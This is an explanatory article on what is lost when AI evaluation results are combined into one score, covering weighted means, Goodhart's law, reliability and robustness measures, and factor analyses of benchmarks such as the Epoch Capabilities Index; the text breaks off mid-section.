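# Reducing AI evaluation results to a single score: what is lost, how the score is gamed, and when to combine results

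## Evaluation results, single scores and Goodhart's law

Evaluating an AI system means running it on a set of tasks and recording how it does. Developers do this many times while they build a model and again before they release it. Buyers, regulators and academics also run tests or read the results of other people's. The usual tool is the benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics, typically one that a research community has picked as a shared way of comparing models. The dataset pairs inputs with the answers the testers want. The metric is the rule for scoring the model's outputs, and its result is usually one number, such as the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

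Even one benchmark can reduce thousands of answers to a single percentage. A thorough evaluation uses several benchmarks and also reports the cost of each answer, how long it took, the kinds of errors that occurred, and whether the system did worse for some users than for others, none of which an accuracy score includes.

*VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of how well models make presentations, graphics, animations and web interfaces, illustrates how much detail a single score omits. Each model gets an overall total, a total for each of those four families, points for content, organisation, visuals and delivery, and, at the most detailed level, a rating on each criterion. The criterion ratings show that typography and legibility were rated badly most often. A developer can act on that finding, but would learn from the total only that the model had lost points somewhere.

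### Profiles and single scores

A dimension is one quality on which a system gets a score, such as accuracy or speed. A profile is a system's set of separate scores, one for each dimension.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a profile with eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Evaluators first score each test by its own method, then convert the result to a common scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent), with a confidence interval. If no suitable test exists for a kind of system, they write "N/A" rather than zero, so that nobody mistakes a missing measurement for a failure. The framework is still a proposal, and Raza and colleagues say the next step is to try it in real deployments.

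A single score is one number that someone computes from a profile. (Other names for it are a composite and an index.) The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the profile into that number, or into a ranking. A familiar one is the weighted mean:

$$S = \sum_k w_k q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the system's score on dimension $k$, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much that dimension counts. The weights add up to 1. If they are all equal, $S$ is the ordinary average.

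An invented example shows why the choice of weights matters. A hospital wants an AI assistant to answer patients' questions and compares three candidates. Each has four scores from 0 to 100, one for each dimension, and higher is better. "Declining to guess" measures how readily the assistant admits that it does not know instead of making something up.

| Assistant (invented) | Accuracy | Declining to guess | Safety | Speed | Mean |
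|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 95 | 75 | 56 | 74 |

On the plain average there is almost nothing between them. But the hospital could use the assistant in two quite different ways. In one, the assistant drafts a reply and a doctor reviews it before the patient sees it. The doctor can catch a made-up answer, so the hospital mostly wants accurate drafts, quickly. In the other, the reply goes straight to the patient, and a confident guess about a drug dose may do harm before anyone notices. The hospital writes down a set of weights for each use:

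| Use (invented) | Accuracy | Declining to guess | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews each answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Nobody reviews the answers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The profiles are the same in both cases. Only the weights change, and whoever tested the assistants could not have known which weights to apply unless the hospital had told them. Deferred aggregation addresses this problem by reporting the profile and combining its parts only once people know what decision they face and what its stakes are. Burnell and colleagues made a related argument in *Science* in 2023, asking AI researchers to publish their results in much finer detail.

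Raza and colleagues build a version of this into their framework. They report the eight dimensions separately and set no default weights, because the right weights depend on the context. If a particular decision needs a summary score, evaluators may compute one, but they must declare the weights before scoring, record them and justify them by the intended use. This still defers the weighting until the decision is known, and fixing the weights before scoring prevents anyone from choosing them to favour a particular system after seeing the results. An evaluator who publishes results without knowing what decisions readers will make has no such weights to declare, and so can report only the separate scores.

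### Decisions that rest on evaluation results

The clearest case is a company choosing a platform to buy. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a panel of technologists, developers and business staff who rated vendors from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. Adding the ratings with equal weights gave each vendor a total between 9 and 90. The paper defends equal weights as a way to teach readers about the market, but recommends that a company about to adopt a platform work out weights that suit its own workload. Nobody kept the individual raters' scores, as the paper acknowledges, so it is impossible to check how far the raters agreed, and a buyer who saw only a vendor's total would not know this.

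When a buyer is deciding whether to deploy an AI system, some results should be enough to settle the decision on their own. Raza and colleagues propose giving a system a 0 for safety if its rate of unsafe actions reaches 20%, however well it did on the other safety tests.

Developers rely on benchmark scores when they release and market models, and they will pay for good ones. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to matter in at least two parts of the European Union's AI Act: the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems (Article 15), and the rules for classifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks (Article 51 and Annex XIII). Researchers generally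 treat the model with the best benchmark score as the state of the art, and benchmarks then influence how developers train and fine-tune the next model.

People need different things from an evaluation result. A regulator may only want to know whether a model exceeds a set threshold, while a buyer wants to know which of five products suits one department. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, therefore asks evaluators to explain why a metric suits the "decision context", how the overall figure relates to subgroup figures, and any weighting they chose.

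### Two separate complaints

Critics of single scores make two complaints that are easily confused. The first is that a single score loses information, even if nobody tries to game it. The second is that a score may reflect what people care about at first but stop doing so once someone tries to raise it.

Averaging loses information even when no vendor cheats. Assistants A and B both average 75, but A scores 40 on declining to guess and B scores 80. A hospital that sees only the average cannot see this difference, because a high result on one dimension makes up for a low result on another. This effect is called compensation.

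*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, in a weighted mean, high scores on other dimensions can compensate for complete failure on a critical one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the critical dimension has weight $w$. A system that scores 0 on that dimension and 1 on all the others has a weighted mean of $1-w$, so it beats a system that scores $b$ on every dimension whenever $0 < b < 1-w$. With four equally weighted dimensions, for example, the first system gets 0.75 and beats one that scores 0.7 on every dimension. No choice of weights prevents this as long as at least two dimensions have positive weight.

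The paper recommends first checking that each system meets the critical requirement, and only then using the composite score to rank the systems that pass. Such a requirement is a floor, a minimum on one dimension that no other result can make up for.

This proof shows that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur. Sometimes the choice of rule changes the scores but not the ranking. *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* recomputed its totals using three other ways of combining the same judgments. Individual totals changed, by 7.31 points for GPT-6 Astra under one of them, but the eight model configurations stayed in the same order under all three.

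*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates several further questions about adding scores up. One is whether the scores share a scale. Putting a legal test and a quantitative test on a range from 0 to 1 does not make a gain of 0.05 the same amount of improvement on both. Another is whether a high score on one test should make up for a low score on another. A lawyer whose research assistant cites a case that cannot be found is not helped by the assistant's skill at arithmetic. A third is whether the total supports a claim about anything beyond the tasks that went into it. A total might support such a claim even if the scores do not share a scale, because a number can predict some narrow outcome quite well without measuring any one underlying ability.

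### Goodhart's law

The second complaint is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described its origin in an encyclopedia entry that a blog later reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly. They looked for a measure of the money supply that had kept a stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, and made it their target. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some breakdown was to be expected in a period with an oil shock and a property boom and bust, but Goodhart was struck that the worst failures seemed to occur in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

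Goodhart stated the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper the following year and lists it as the first reference to the law. The original wording is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

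Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar view, and Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks he probably did so before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples came from schools in Texarkana, where contractors' pay depended on how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell's account of people with a reason to cheat is closer to what most people now mean by Goodhart's law than Goodhart's own example, a statistical relationship that broke down when policy changed.

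The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She adapted it from Keith Hoskin, who, writing about accountability in 1996, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

By then the law was being applied well beyond monetary policy, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that the term may have become ambiguous. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four variants by mechanism.

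AI is especially prone to Goodhart's law. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a deep learning model means adjusting it to do better on a chosen measure, so the measure is the target by definition. Training is one source of optimisation pressure, the effort that goes into raising a score. Developers add more when they select the best-scoring of several versions or deliberately game a test.

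People also game targets without any AI, as Thomas and Uminsky show with a case from English hospitals in the 2000s. After the government set a target for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff for the emergency department, and some left patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. The gap is large, though it does not measure gaming exactly because patients may misremember how long they waited.

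Publishing a profile of separate scores keeps the information that a single score loses, but it protects less well against Goodhart's law, because a vendor can also train for four scores. Thomas and Uminsky still recommend several metrics over a single score, partly because they argue that several are harder to game at once. Manheim similarly separates the problem of choosing a metric that matches the goal from the related problem of keeping people from exploiting it.

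A score that becomes a target can stop being a good measure, but it doesn't always, so the popular wording also overstates the case. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a score as the goal plus an error, and examine what happens to the goal as systems are selected for ever higher scores. If both goal and error follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising, even though the score gets worse at telling the top systems apart. In another of their cases, the error can occasionally be enormous, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the expected goal down towards its minimum. In practice, people can't directly observe the goal or the error, so a hospital looking at a vendor's rising score has no simple way to tell which case applies.

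## Find out what the summary removes

Assistants A and B have the same mean but very different profiles, and such pairs are common. If each of the four scores is a whole number from 0 to 100, 176,851 profiles have a mean of exactly 75.

Changing the weights only changes which profiles end up with the same score. A weighted mean stays where it is whenever the weighted changes add up to zero:

$$\sum_k w_k\,\Delta q_k = 0$$

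Under the hospital's weights for unreviewed replies, an assistant that loses 4 points on safety (0.3 × 4 = 1.2) and gains 6 on accuracy (0.2 × 6 = 1.2) keeps the same overall score. The missing detail matters only if it would have changed the hospital's choice, which is easy to work out for the three assistants.

### What the profiles are worth to the hospital

The two sets of weights give each assistant a value for each use. For example, A's value with a doctor's review is 0.6 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 85.

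| Assistant (invented) | Mean | A doctor reviews each answer | Nobody reviews the answers | Average of the two uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 85 | 69.5 | 77.25 |
| B | 75 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| C | 74 | 70.2 | 80.1 | 75.15 |

If a doctor reviews the replies, the hospital should buy A. If nobody does, it should buy C, the assistant with the lowest mean.

Suppose the hospital thinks the two uses equally likely and will know which one it faces by the time it buys. With the profiles in hand, it buys A in one case and C in the other, and on average gets (85 + 80.1) / 2 = 82.55. With only the means, finding out the use doesn't help, because the numbers 75, 75 and 74 give no reason to match a particular assistant to a particular use. The hospital buys the same assistant either way, and the best it can do is A, worth 77.25 on average. The profiles are therefore worth 5.3 points. (This is slightly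 generous to the means, which don't separate A from B. A hospital that tossed a coin between those two would average 77.125.)

The gain depends on how unsure the hospital is. If there is a 90% chance that a doctor will review the replies, always buying A yields 83.45 and choosing from the profiles yields 84.51, only about 1 point more. The profiles also help very little if the hospital has to buy before it knows how the replies will be used. A is then the best purchase, slightly ahead of B, and a hospital that saw only the means could have picked A by luck.

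The profiles can't make the hospital worse off, though, and the reason is general. Anyone who has the profiles can compute the means, ignore everything else, and make whatever choice they would have made from the means alone. Write $q$ for the candidates' profiles, $S(q)$ for their single scores, $d$ for a rule that turns what the buyer sees into a choice, and $u$ for the value of that choice. Every rule that uses only $S(q)$ is also a rule that uses $q$, so the best rule of the wider kind does at least as well:

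$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(d(q),\,q)\big] \;\ge\; \max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(d(S(q)),\,q)\big]$$

The American statistician David Blackwell proved a much more general result in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever they value, exactly when someone with the first could produce the second from it, adding random noise if necessary. This ranking, called Blackwell's ordering, leaves many pairs unranked. For example, nobody can work out an accuracy score from a safety score or the reverse, so some buyers would prefer one and some the other. But a profile always ranks at least as high as any score computed from it. The two are equally useful when the extra detail wouldn't change the choice, as when one assistant is best on every dimension.

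The argument assumes one decision-maker who can read all the results without effort or mistakes. A buyer comparing 40 products on nine dimensions has 360 numbers to read. If the time this takes, or the mistakes a tired reader makes, outweigh the benefit of a better choice, the buyer is better off with a single score.

The argument also assumes that the way results are reported doesn't change them. But developers may optimize for whichever figures are published, as Goodhart's law suggests, so publishing a profile instead of a score may lead to different products, better or worse. Blackwell's ordering compares two ways of reporting the same products, so it can't settle which figures a publisher should announce to the developers whose products are being tested.

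### Similar scores, different behaviour

The most obvious things a summary removes are trade-offs, which matter a good deal for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) brings together fourteen studies of agents that help run and maintain industrial equipment. In one study, a team gave an agent 40 tasks with extended reasoning on and then off. The overall quality score was similar both ways. With reasoning on, however, the clarity rating rose from 61% to 92% and the rate of made-up content fell from 12% to 5%, while the agent was no better at retrieving data and took 18.3 seconds instead of 15.1. The extra three seconds may be worthwhile for an engineer who reads the reports, but not for a program that only uses the data.

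Another of these studies compared two ways of organising an agent. They scored about the same on single requests, but in longer conversations one was 4.2 times slower than the other from the second turn to the fifth. A test of single requests could not have shown this slowdown, because it came from a difference in how the two reused earlier results.

A summary can also leave out differences in time and text processing when the accuracy scores are far apart. In a third comparison, an agent that looked up documents once got 50–68% of the marks for accuracy in 9 to 20 seconds. One that searched repeatedly got about 90%, but needed roughly two minutes and between 4.5 and 10 times as much text processing. An accuracy leaderboard would show only that the repeated search scored higher. These tests were small (the last used ten tasks), and the teams worked on the same benchmark and shared an institutional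 background, so the results are better as illustrations than as estimates of how large such trade-offs usually are.

A larger study of coding agents supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. Two of the best agents, Sonar running on Claude Opus 4.5 and Trae running on Doubao, fixed almost the same share of the bugs (79.2% and 78.5%). But Sonar spent 39.3% of its steps on validation (running tests or reproducing the bug), while Trae spent 0.1%.

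Trae is unusual because, across the 19 agents, those that validated more tended to succeed more. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that Trae's model was strong enough to write correct fixes without testing them. The two agents are nearly interchangeable for someone who only counts fixed bugs, but a developer who has to approve each fix gets a record of tests from the other agent and almost none from Trae.

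### Failures that fall on a few tasks or people

An average also leaves out how failures are spread across tasks. Two agents might each succeed 90% of the time. One always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. The other has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any task. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but they can't avoid the second agent's failures this way. It would succeed at the same task five times in a row only 59% of the time.

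Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running every task several times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the consistency of the outcomes is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. So although the two agents have the same accuracy, the one with fixed failures gets a consistency of 1, and the one with random failures gets 0.8² = 0.64, given enough runs.

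Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of customer service. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but an overall reliability score improved only a little. That score covered consistency, robustness and how well the agents could predict their own failures. The researchers argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable working alone.

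An overall score can hide failures that affect particular groups of people. In the best-known case, from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial systems that classified photographs of faces as male or female. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) uses this audit to show what an overall accuracy of 90% can leave out. Error rates reached 34.7% for women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% for men with lighter skin.

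Overall accuracy is itself a weighted mean of the groups' accuracies, with each group's share of the test photographs as its weight, so errors on a small group have little effect on it. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of a test set and the product had an error rate of 34.7% for them and 0.8% for everyone else, its overall accuracy would still be 97.5%.

If the mix of cases differs between two systems, the overall figures can even reverse the order. Suppose the hospital has been trying out two more assistants in different departments and compares their records:

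| Assistant (invented) | Routine questions | Difficult questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 80 of 100 right (80%) |
| E | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) | 59 of 100 right (59%) |

E is better than D at both routine and difficult questions, yet D scores 21 points higher overall because D's department mostly asked routine questions. This is Simpson's paradox. If each system answered 50 questions of each kind, D would score 65% and E 72.5%. A benchmark that gives every system the same questions prevents this reversal because every average covers the same mix, but the reversal can occur in records from real use, where the mix can differ between systems.

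Successful and failed runs also involve different mixes of tasks, which can reverse a comparison between them. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 of their agents, by between 14% and 112%. But agents take more steps on harder tasks and also fail at them more often, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because it mixes strong agents with weak ones, and the strong ones may simply be more thorough. Still, a company that cut off long runs to save money would be acting on a pattern that reverses when the task is held constant.

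A correlation can mislead in a similar way. Image classifiers that do better on data like their training data usually also do better on unfamiliar data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found large subsets of the unfamiliar data, sometimes more than half of it, where the models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. They searched specifically for such subsets, so an arbitrary subset may not behave this way. But the subsets had coherent content, and a user whose cases resembled one of them would do badly by picking the model with the best score on familiar data.

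### Changes that cancel out

People also use averages to check that a change has done no harm. Developers often compress a model, storing its internal numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and then report that accuracy has hardly changed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 such comparisons in public records. The typical share of questions on which the two versions got different results was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

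Singh also ran a controlled experiment on two compression methods. In one case, with 1,000 mathematics questions, the methods scored 74.28% and 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. But 9.12% of the answers were right only under the first method, and 8.54% only under the second. This was the most extreme of eight cases, but even in the median case, the share of answers that were right under only one method was 12.7 times the gap between the scores.

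Such disagreement makes it harder to show that two models perform equally well. If $p_d$ is the share of questions on which they disagree and $m$ is the largest accuracy difference the tester would tolerate, the number of questions needed is roughly

$$n \approx 6.18\,\frac{p_d}{m^2}$$

The constant assumes a 5% error rate, an 80% chance of success and no true difference. With 17.66% disagreement and a tolerance of 2 points, 2,730 questions are needed, nearly three times as many as the experiment used. A gap of 0.58 points on 1,000 questions is small, but it is too little evidence of equivalence. Outsiders usually can't check such claims, since none of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited included question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim.

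*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, introduced two measures that reveal this kind of cancelling, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* sets them beside the ordinary net change. All three start from the change on each item, $\delta_i$, which is the item's score after some alteration minus its score before. With $N$ items, the net change $L$ is the mean:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i$$

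Item instability ignores the direction of each change and averages its size:

$$\mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation looks only at the items that got worse by the most. Sort the changes from the lowest upwards, so that $\delta_{(1)}$ is the largest drop, and average the worst fraction $q$ of them, often a tenth:

$$\mathrm{WTD}_q = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\delta_{(j)}, \qquad m=\lceil qN\rceil$$

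Here $m$ is the number of items in that fraction, rounded up, and the minus sign makes a deterioration positive. Net change is the average gain minus the average loss, and instability is their sum, so a reader who has both can work out the average gain and the average loss.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* illustrates the measures with three constructed states of 100 items. The net change is zero in all of them:

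| What happens to the 100 items | Net change | Item instability | Worst-tail degradation (worst tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 items gain 0.20 and 50 lose 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nothing changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 before and after | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Instability reveals the state in which half the items got worse, but not the ten bad items in the last row, because all three formulas measure change and those items were just as bad before. An assistant that always gave the wrong dose for the same ten drugs would look perfectly stable. To find such items, an evaluator has to rank items by how bad they are rather than by how much they changed. In a simulation of this situation, the estimated worst-tail degradation was 0.0013, while the estimated loss on the worst tenth of cases was 0.7911, close to its true value of 0.80.

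A real experiment gave results like those of the state with balanced gains and losses. Zhang and colleagues put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless invented words in front of questions from four benchmarks, which should not affect the answer. They tested eight models, mostly with reasoning switched off, and sampled 20 answers per question with the nonsense and 20 without. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports a median absolute net change of 0.68 percentage points across the resulting 32 comparisons, and a median item instability of 6.78 points.

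Part of that tenfold gap is noise. Two sets of 20 answers from the same model will differ by chance, and because instability counts changes in either direction, these differences add up instead of cancelling. Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise by drawing both sets from the answers given without the nonsense, then subtracted it. The median adjusted instability is about 0.04, still around six times the net change. The 32 comparisons reuse the same questions and include closely related models, so they amount to one dataset rather than 32 separate confirmations.

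Most of the change came from a small share of the questions. After the noise adjustment, Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by only 3 points overall. The questions themselves had almost no effect on which ones a model did worse on. On one benchmark, the average correlation between different models' changes was 0.00, so a user couldn't find the affected questions by reading them or by testing another model. Letting models reason before they answered reduced the problem considerably but didn't eliminate it.

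A plain accuracy score can still carry much of this information. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), average performance accounts for 92.4% of the variation across models and datasets in robustness, meaning how consistently a model answers when the same question comes in different forms. Some of this is arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to be inconsistent. The score is much less useful for telling apart models of similar accuracy. In the experiment with invented words, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 began at 81.2% and 80.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. On its worst-affected tenth of the questions, GPT-5.4 lost 26.2 points and GPT-5.5 lost 10.

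## Check whether one number is enough

A single score loses less useful information if systems that do well on one test usually do well on the others. Separate results then mostly repeat the same information. An average can even be more informative than any one result, because each result is affected by chance and by the peculiarities of its test, and averaging partly cancels these effects.

Charles Spearman and William Brown, working separately, published a formula in 1910 that shows how much they cancel. Suppose every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$, and the mean gives $k$ tests equal weight. The share of the mean's variation that comes from whatever the tests have in common is

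$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If $r$ is 0.73, the share is 73% for one test and 96% for the mean of nine. The mean is therefore a more reliable guide than any one test to which model is better in general.

But the formula treats everything specific to a single test as noise. Lucky guesses and badly worded questions are noise, but a test may also measure a real skill that the others don't, and averaging the scores would obscure that skill from a buyer who needs it.

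### How closely tests agree

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated the rank correlation between each pair of 17 benchmarks (its description of the method gives 15). A rank correlation is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

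Some of these correlations rest on as few as five models tested on both benchmarks. Epoch also warns that the correlations depend heavily on the range of models included. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

Factor analysis examines all the tests at once to find a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain why the scores move together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One factor was enough, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark correlated with it above 0.76.

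This is much the same finding as Epoch's. If every pair of tests correlates at $r$, a single factor accounts for a share $r$ of the variance, so we would expect correlations of 0.73 to give a share of about 75%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Plain averages are hard to compare because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Developers stop running old benchmarks once every model gets nearly everything right, and they rarely run new ones on old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

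They assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

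Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.97 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of 23%, 48% and 88%, respectively.

The fitting works as follows:

1. Collect the known scores and drop any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. This left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.
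2. Start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
3. Adjust all of them together until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values.
4. Fix the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore give one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

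Two models that never took the same test can now be compared through other models that took both tests. If those other models did much worse on the second test, the fit estimates that it is harder, and a score of 40% on it may indicate more capability than 90% on the first.

Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and past scores can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new results.

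The predictions fit the scores well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. But most of these scores were used in the fit, so the percentages are stronger evidence that one number can summarise the data than that it can predict new results.

A more demanding check used results from METR, which measures the length, in human working time, of the tasks a model can complete. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a line predicting the logarithm of METR's figure from the combined capability score, then tested it on the rest. The line had an $R^2$ of 0.85, so it accounted for 85% of the variation. Repeating this with one benchmark at a time gave a median $R^2$ of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Six single benchmarks beat the combined score, but each had at most 13 data points.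 Two well-known benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, did worse than guessing the average. This is good evidence that a combined score is steadier than a typical single test, at least for predicting another broad measure of capability.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue, but use the method because it's simple and works fairly well. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field, and it now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The overall index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that go into it, but the lowest correlation is 0.46.

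### What one factor leaves out

The errors in Ho and colleagues' predictions have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine this pattern. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance between models, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch's data, the first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as a measure of general capability would.

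The second component had positive weights on tests of agents doing office and computer tasks, and negative weights on tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. This component was only borderline significant, and Epoch filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

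The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters to a buyer with an unusual need, because under the second explanation, a skill that no developer has worked on may not improve when the others do. The author takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation.

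Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor has already weakened. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks. Among models released from September 2024, when developers began training them to reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64%. The average correlation between the benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43.

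The second figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. With so few models, even unrelated tests can produce a large first component by chance. The benchmarks were also getting old. As the best models approach full marks, the remaining differences between them are small and partly due to luck, which lowers the correlations even if no model has specialised. The decline is therefore weak evidence on its own that models have become more specialised, but it is a reason to repeat the analysis on newer tests.

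A larger and more recent analysis finds a dominant factor that doesn't capture everything the benchmarks measure. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026 to test whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, measure anything that the other eight don't. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. One model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds beforehand and ran two tests.

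The structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variance, and the first factor accounted for 9.53 of the twelve units. The second accounted for 0.91, but it would have had to exceed 1.57, the threshold set by random data of the same shape, to count as a factor. There was still only one factor after Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, so by this test the economic benchmarks aren't distinct.

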